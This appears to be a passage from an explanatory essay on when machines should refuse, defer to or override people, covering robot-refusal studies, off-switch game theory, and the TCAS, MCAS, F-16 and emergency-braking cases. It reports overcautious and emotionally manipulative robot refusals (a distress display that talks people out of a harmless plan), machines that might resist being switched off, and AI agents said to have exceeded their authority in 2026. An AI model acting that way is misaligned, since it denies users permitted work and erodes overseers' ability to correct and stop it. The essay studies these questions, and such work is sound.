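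In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward at the next command.

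The refusal worked well because it named a fact the person could address, but the robot had no way to check the promise. A careless or dishonest partner could get past any refusal if the machine accepted every such assurance, but a machine that never accepted them would keep refusing after the danger had passed. The demonstration was also a simple scripted exchange with hand-written explanations, so it shows that the mechanism can run but doesn't measure how often it would refuse correctly.

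A refusal can also suggest what to do next. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps a person lay red and black tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack. The person still controls where the robot goes, but can't use it to make that mistake.

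People appear to prefer this kind of refusal. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), participants rated a robot's responses in short written scenarios, such as one in which a supervisor tells it to lift a crate above its rated capacity. They found refusals that offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley, the most trustworthy, and expressions of worry the most empathic.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a simulation for training robots. A rule that blocked risky actions eliminated unsafe obedience. Penalising safety violations during training made the robots more cautious but less efficient. Over-refusal is similar to the false-alarm problem, but a needless refusal stops the work as well as interrupting it. The simulated partner's trust follows fixed formulas, so the results can't show how a real supervisor would feel after repeated refusals.

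Gentle wording has a drawback when the command is wrong. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that a robot that asks for clarification of an improper command, instead of rejecting it, can be a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders. One possible reason is that a question implies the robot might agree. A question therefore suits the doubtful enoxaparin dose better than the fraudulent opioid prescription.

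They also describe an experiment in which people told a robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot had just built the red tower, and it protested when told to knock it down. If the person insisted, the robot showed distress, and after three repeated requests it obeyed. According to the review, such protests can dissuade people. A follow-up, *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), found no significant difference between how people behaved with a humanoid robot and with a non-humanoid one.

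But a machine can dissuade someone without correcting a mistake. The red tower's fall would have hurt nobody, so people who relented gave up a harmless plan because a machine seemed upset. In the speaking rule, that counts towards *b*, the chance of spoiling a right decision. A display of distress gives a doctor no information about the patient's kidneys, and designers have good reason to leave it out.

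### The case for deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal argument for deference. It models a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but which is unsure how valuable a particular action would be to her. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

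Let U be the action's value to her, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot considers possible. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Then:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone even without being told to obey, because the human's choice gives it information about U.

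Real people make mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

An invented example shows how good the human's judgement has to be. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who judges correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, then:

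value of deferring = 0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4

| Chance that the person judges correctly (r) | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |

Deferring is better when r exceeds 0.6, which is how often the robot would be right if it always acted. So when gains and losses are equal, deferring is better if the person judges better than the robot does alone.

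This makes overconfidence dangerous. Suppose the robot estimates a 95 per cent chance that the action is good when the true chance is 60 per cent, and its partner is right 90 per cent of the time. The robot calculates an average payoff of 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. It actually gets 2 on average, when deferring would have given 5.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot will ask permission so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

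The robot can also influence r. Suppose the person would be right only 55 per cent of the time, which makes deferring worth 1.5, less than acting alone. If the robot states its reservations before she makes her final choice, she may judge better. With the figures for the firm reservation used earlier, she corrects half of her wrong decisions and gives up a fifth of her right ones:

new r = 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.665

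Deferring is now worth 2.65, more than the 2 from acting alone, so once the robot has voiced its objection, it no longer has a reason to override her. This depends on whether she can tell good objections from bad ones. If she followed suggestions at the same rates as the Nigerian health workers (37 per cent of helpful ones and 34 per cent of unhelpful ones), r would fall to 0.53 and deferring would be worth only 1.3.

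Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who sometimes chooses badly. If it always obeys, it can never do better than she does. It can instead use all her orders so far to infer what she wants, then choose the action that best fits. They measure the benefit as:

autonomy advantage = average value of the robot's choice − average value of obeying

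"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of a person, if it makes the best possible use of her orders, never does worse on average than it would by always obeying her. It obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes. The more she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence.

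The proof no longer holds if the robot's model of its owner's preferences omits something she cares about. A delivery robot might have learned her preferences about speed and price but have no concept of noise. If she sent it the long way round to avoid waking a baby, it would treat the order as a mistake and take the short way. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model lacks relevant considerations disobeys too much, whereas one whose model includes irrelevant ones errs towards obedience. They therefore favour more complex models.

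They also suggest checking how a robot responds to its first order. A robot that estimates a person's preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make her orders most probable, should nearly always obey her first order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should be more obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

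The prescribing software has the delivery robot's problem whenever the patient's record is incomplete. In practice, this problem seems a stronger reason for deference than the off-switch proof, which assumes a perfect judge. Both models and Mirsky's proposal also assume that the machine's only aim is its partner's good. A machine with other aims might have no reason to leave its off switch working, so people need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

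### Machines with authority over pilots and drivers

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates between aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still do the flying. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

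The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing everyone on board.

TCAS gave the crews the right instructions, which the controller could not see, but the danger came from having two authorities. The aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, and they would probably also have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This gives the machine's instruction priority without taking the controls away from the pilots.

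The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots kept bringing the nose up and MCAS kept pushing it down, until the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that the pilots' manuals did not describe it. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely.

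Pilots knew about MCAS by March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. That crew also switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail surface by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing how to disengage a machine is of little use if pilots can't then undo what it did. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once per event, and never to push harder than pilots could counteract with the control column.

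Still, some overrides work well. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs, and returns control. NASA, which helped develop it, lists its priorities in order as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot, and avoiding a collision. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a competent pilot would normally have acted already. It has saved pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns and could not have responded to a warning. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

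Automatic emergency braking does something similar in cars, usually after a warning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, found that cars with only a warning hit the vehicle in front about 27 per cent less often, while cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so about 50 per cent less often. The models and drivers may have differed in other ways, but the larger reduction is what one would expect if some drivers respond too late to a warning. The US road-safety regulator estimated that the automatic braking rule it adopted in 2024 would save at least 360 lives a year.

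Automatic systems can also brake by mistake. A driver can't ignore this as they could a false warning, because the car has already slowed. The regulator has investigated complaints that some Honda cars braked hard with nothing in the way, which can cause a rear-end crash.

### What makes an override defensible?

The cases differ in ways that the invented +10/−10 example helps to explain.

| | Time to react | Evidence | Human control |
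|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | About half a minute | Signals from both aircraft | Pilots fly throughout, but in 2002 the rules on priority were unclear |
| Original MCAS | Seconds, again and again | One sensor | Pilots did not know of it at first, and could not always undo its effects |
| F-16 ground avoidance | A second or two | Aircraft position and a terrain map | Pilots know of it, can cancel it and soon regain control |
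| Emergency braking | A second or two | Radar, cameras or both | Drivers can often cancel it, but the action is brief |

Time matters because r is the chance that the person judges correctly before it is too late. An unconscious pilot cannot judge at all, and a driver looking at the radio may judge poorly for the next second. In the hospital, the doctor and pharmacist usually have minutes or hours to check an enoxaparin dose. They can use that time to raise r, so a shortage of time seldom justifies an override there.

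Sensor reliability determines how often the machine is right when it acts. A single faulty sensor could make MCAS wrongly push the plane's nose down every few seconds, because each push relied on the same bad reading. An outdated kidney result in a hospital record can mislead software in the same way, however sound its reasoning. A new blood test would help, but repeating the calculation would only reuse the outdated result.

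If people can reverse a wrong action in time, the machine has more reason to act. Suppose someone could undo half of the bad actions in the example before they did any harm. Acting alone would then be worth 6 − 2 = 4 instead of 2. Deferring would be worth 8r − 2, because half of the bad actions that the person wrongly allowed could be undone too, so deferring would be better only if r exceeded 0.75. But someone would have to be able to undo those actions in practice. If the software silently halves a dose, the doctor can restore it with one click, but she may learn of the change only after the patient has had a clot.

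This is why people need to know that a machine can override them, notice when it does, and be able to stop it. If a machine fails this condition, the case for letting it override people should be very strong on the other conditions. This condition isn't absolute. The toddler in the self-driving car should not be able to disengage the system, though a responsible adult elsewhere could have that power.

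For the disputed enoxaparin order, these conditions favour voicing a reservation over overriding the doctor. The machine might reasonably refuse the order if the dose could be fatal and the doctor has not addressed the evidence, as long as she can take the order to a pharmacist who can approve it. The pharmacist can ask what she knows, so the patient doesn't lose treatment because of an old test result.

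### Who answers for an override?

When a machine only advises, the person who makes the decision is usually responsible for it, though the machine's makers may share the blame for bad advice. But Mirsky and Stone hold that designers become accountable for the consequences once they give a robot the ability to override its handler. That seems right as a starting point, because it would be unfair to blame a pilot for an action she opposed and could not stop.

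People other than designers are also involved. A hospital might set the dose limit at which software cancels orders, a manager might ignore reports of false alarms, and a regulator might approve the system on poor evidence. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. After the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the regulator about MCAS. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot they had prosecuted. These cases suggest that existing law can be used against organisations and managers as well as the person at the controls, though often only after a disaster and years of argument. Mirsky cites legal scholars who think that accountability for autonomous machines needs new rules, not just copies of the rules for people.

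If a machine can override its user, there is also a question of who is responsible when it fails to. If a car can brake by itself and doesn't, its driver may say that she relied on it. If prescribing software can cancel lethal doses and lets one through, the doctor may say the same. Makers therefore have to state which dangers the machine will act on.

Records can make responsibility easier to trace. They should include what the machine detected, what the person had decided, what the machine did and whether anyone tried to stop it. An emergency may leave the machine no time to explain an override beforehand, but it can do so afterwards. Mirsky notes that an override that contradicts people's intuition may erode trust even when the outcome is good. She also cites a study in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when it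 gave explanations in a fixed sequence.

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded the authority people had given them, which strengthens the case for limits that a machine cannot remove on its own. Whoever gives a machine the power to override should therefore be able to name in advance who can withdraw that power and who will be accountable if the machine is wrong.
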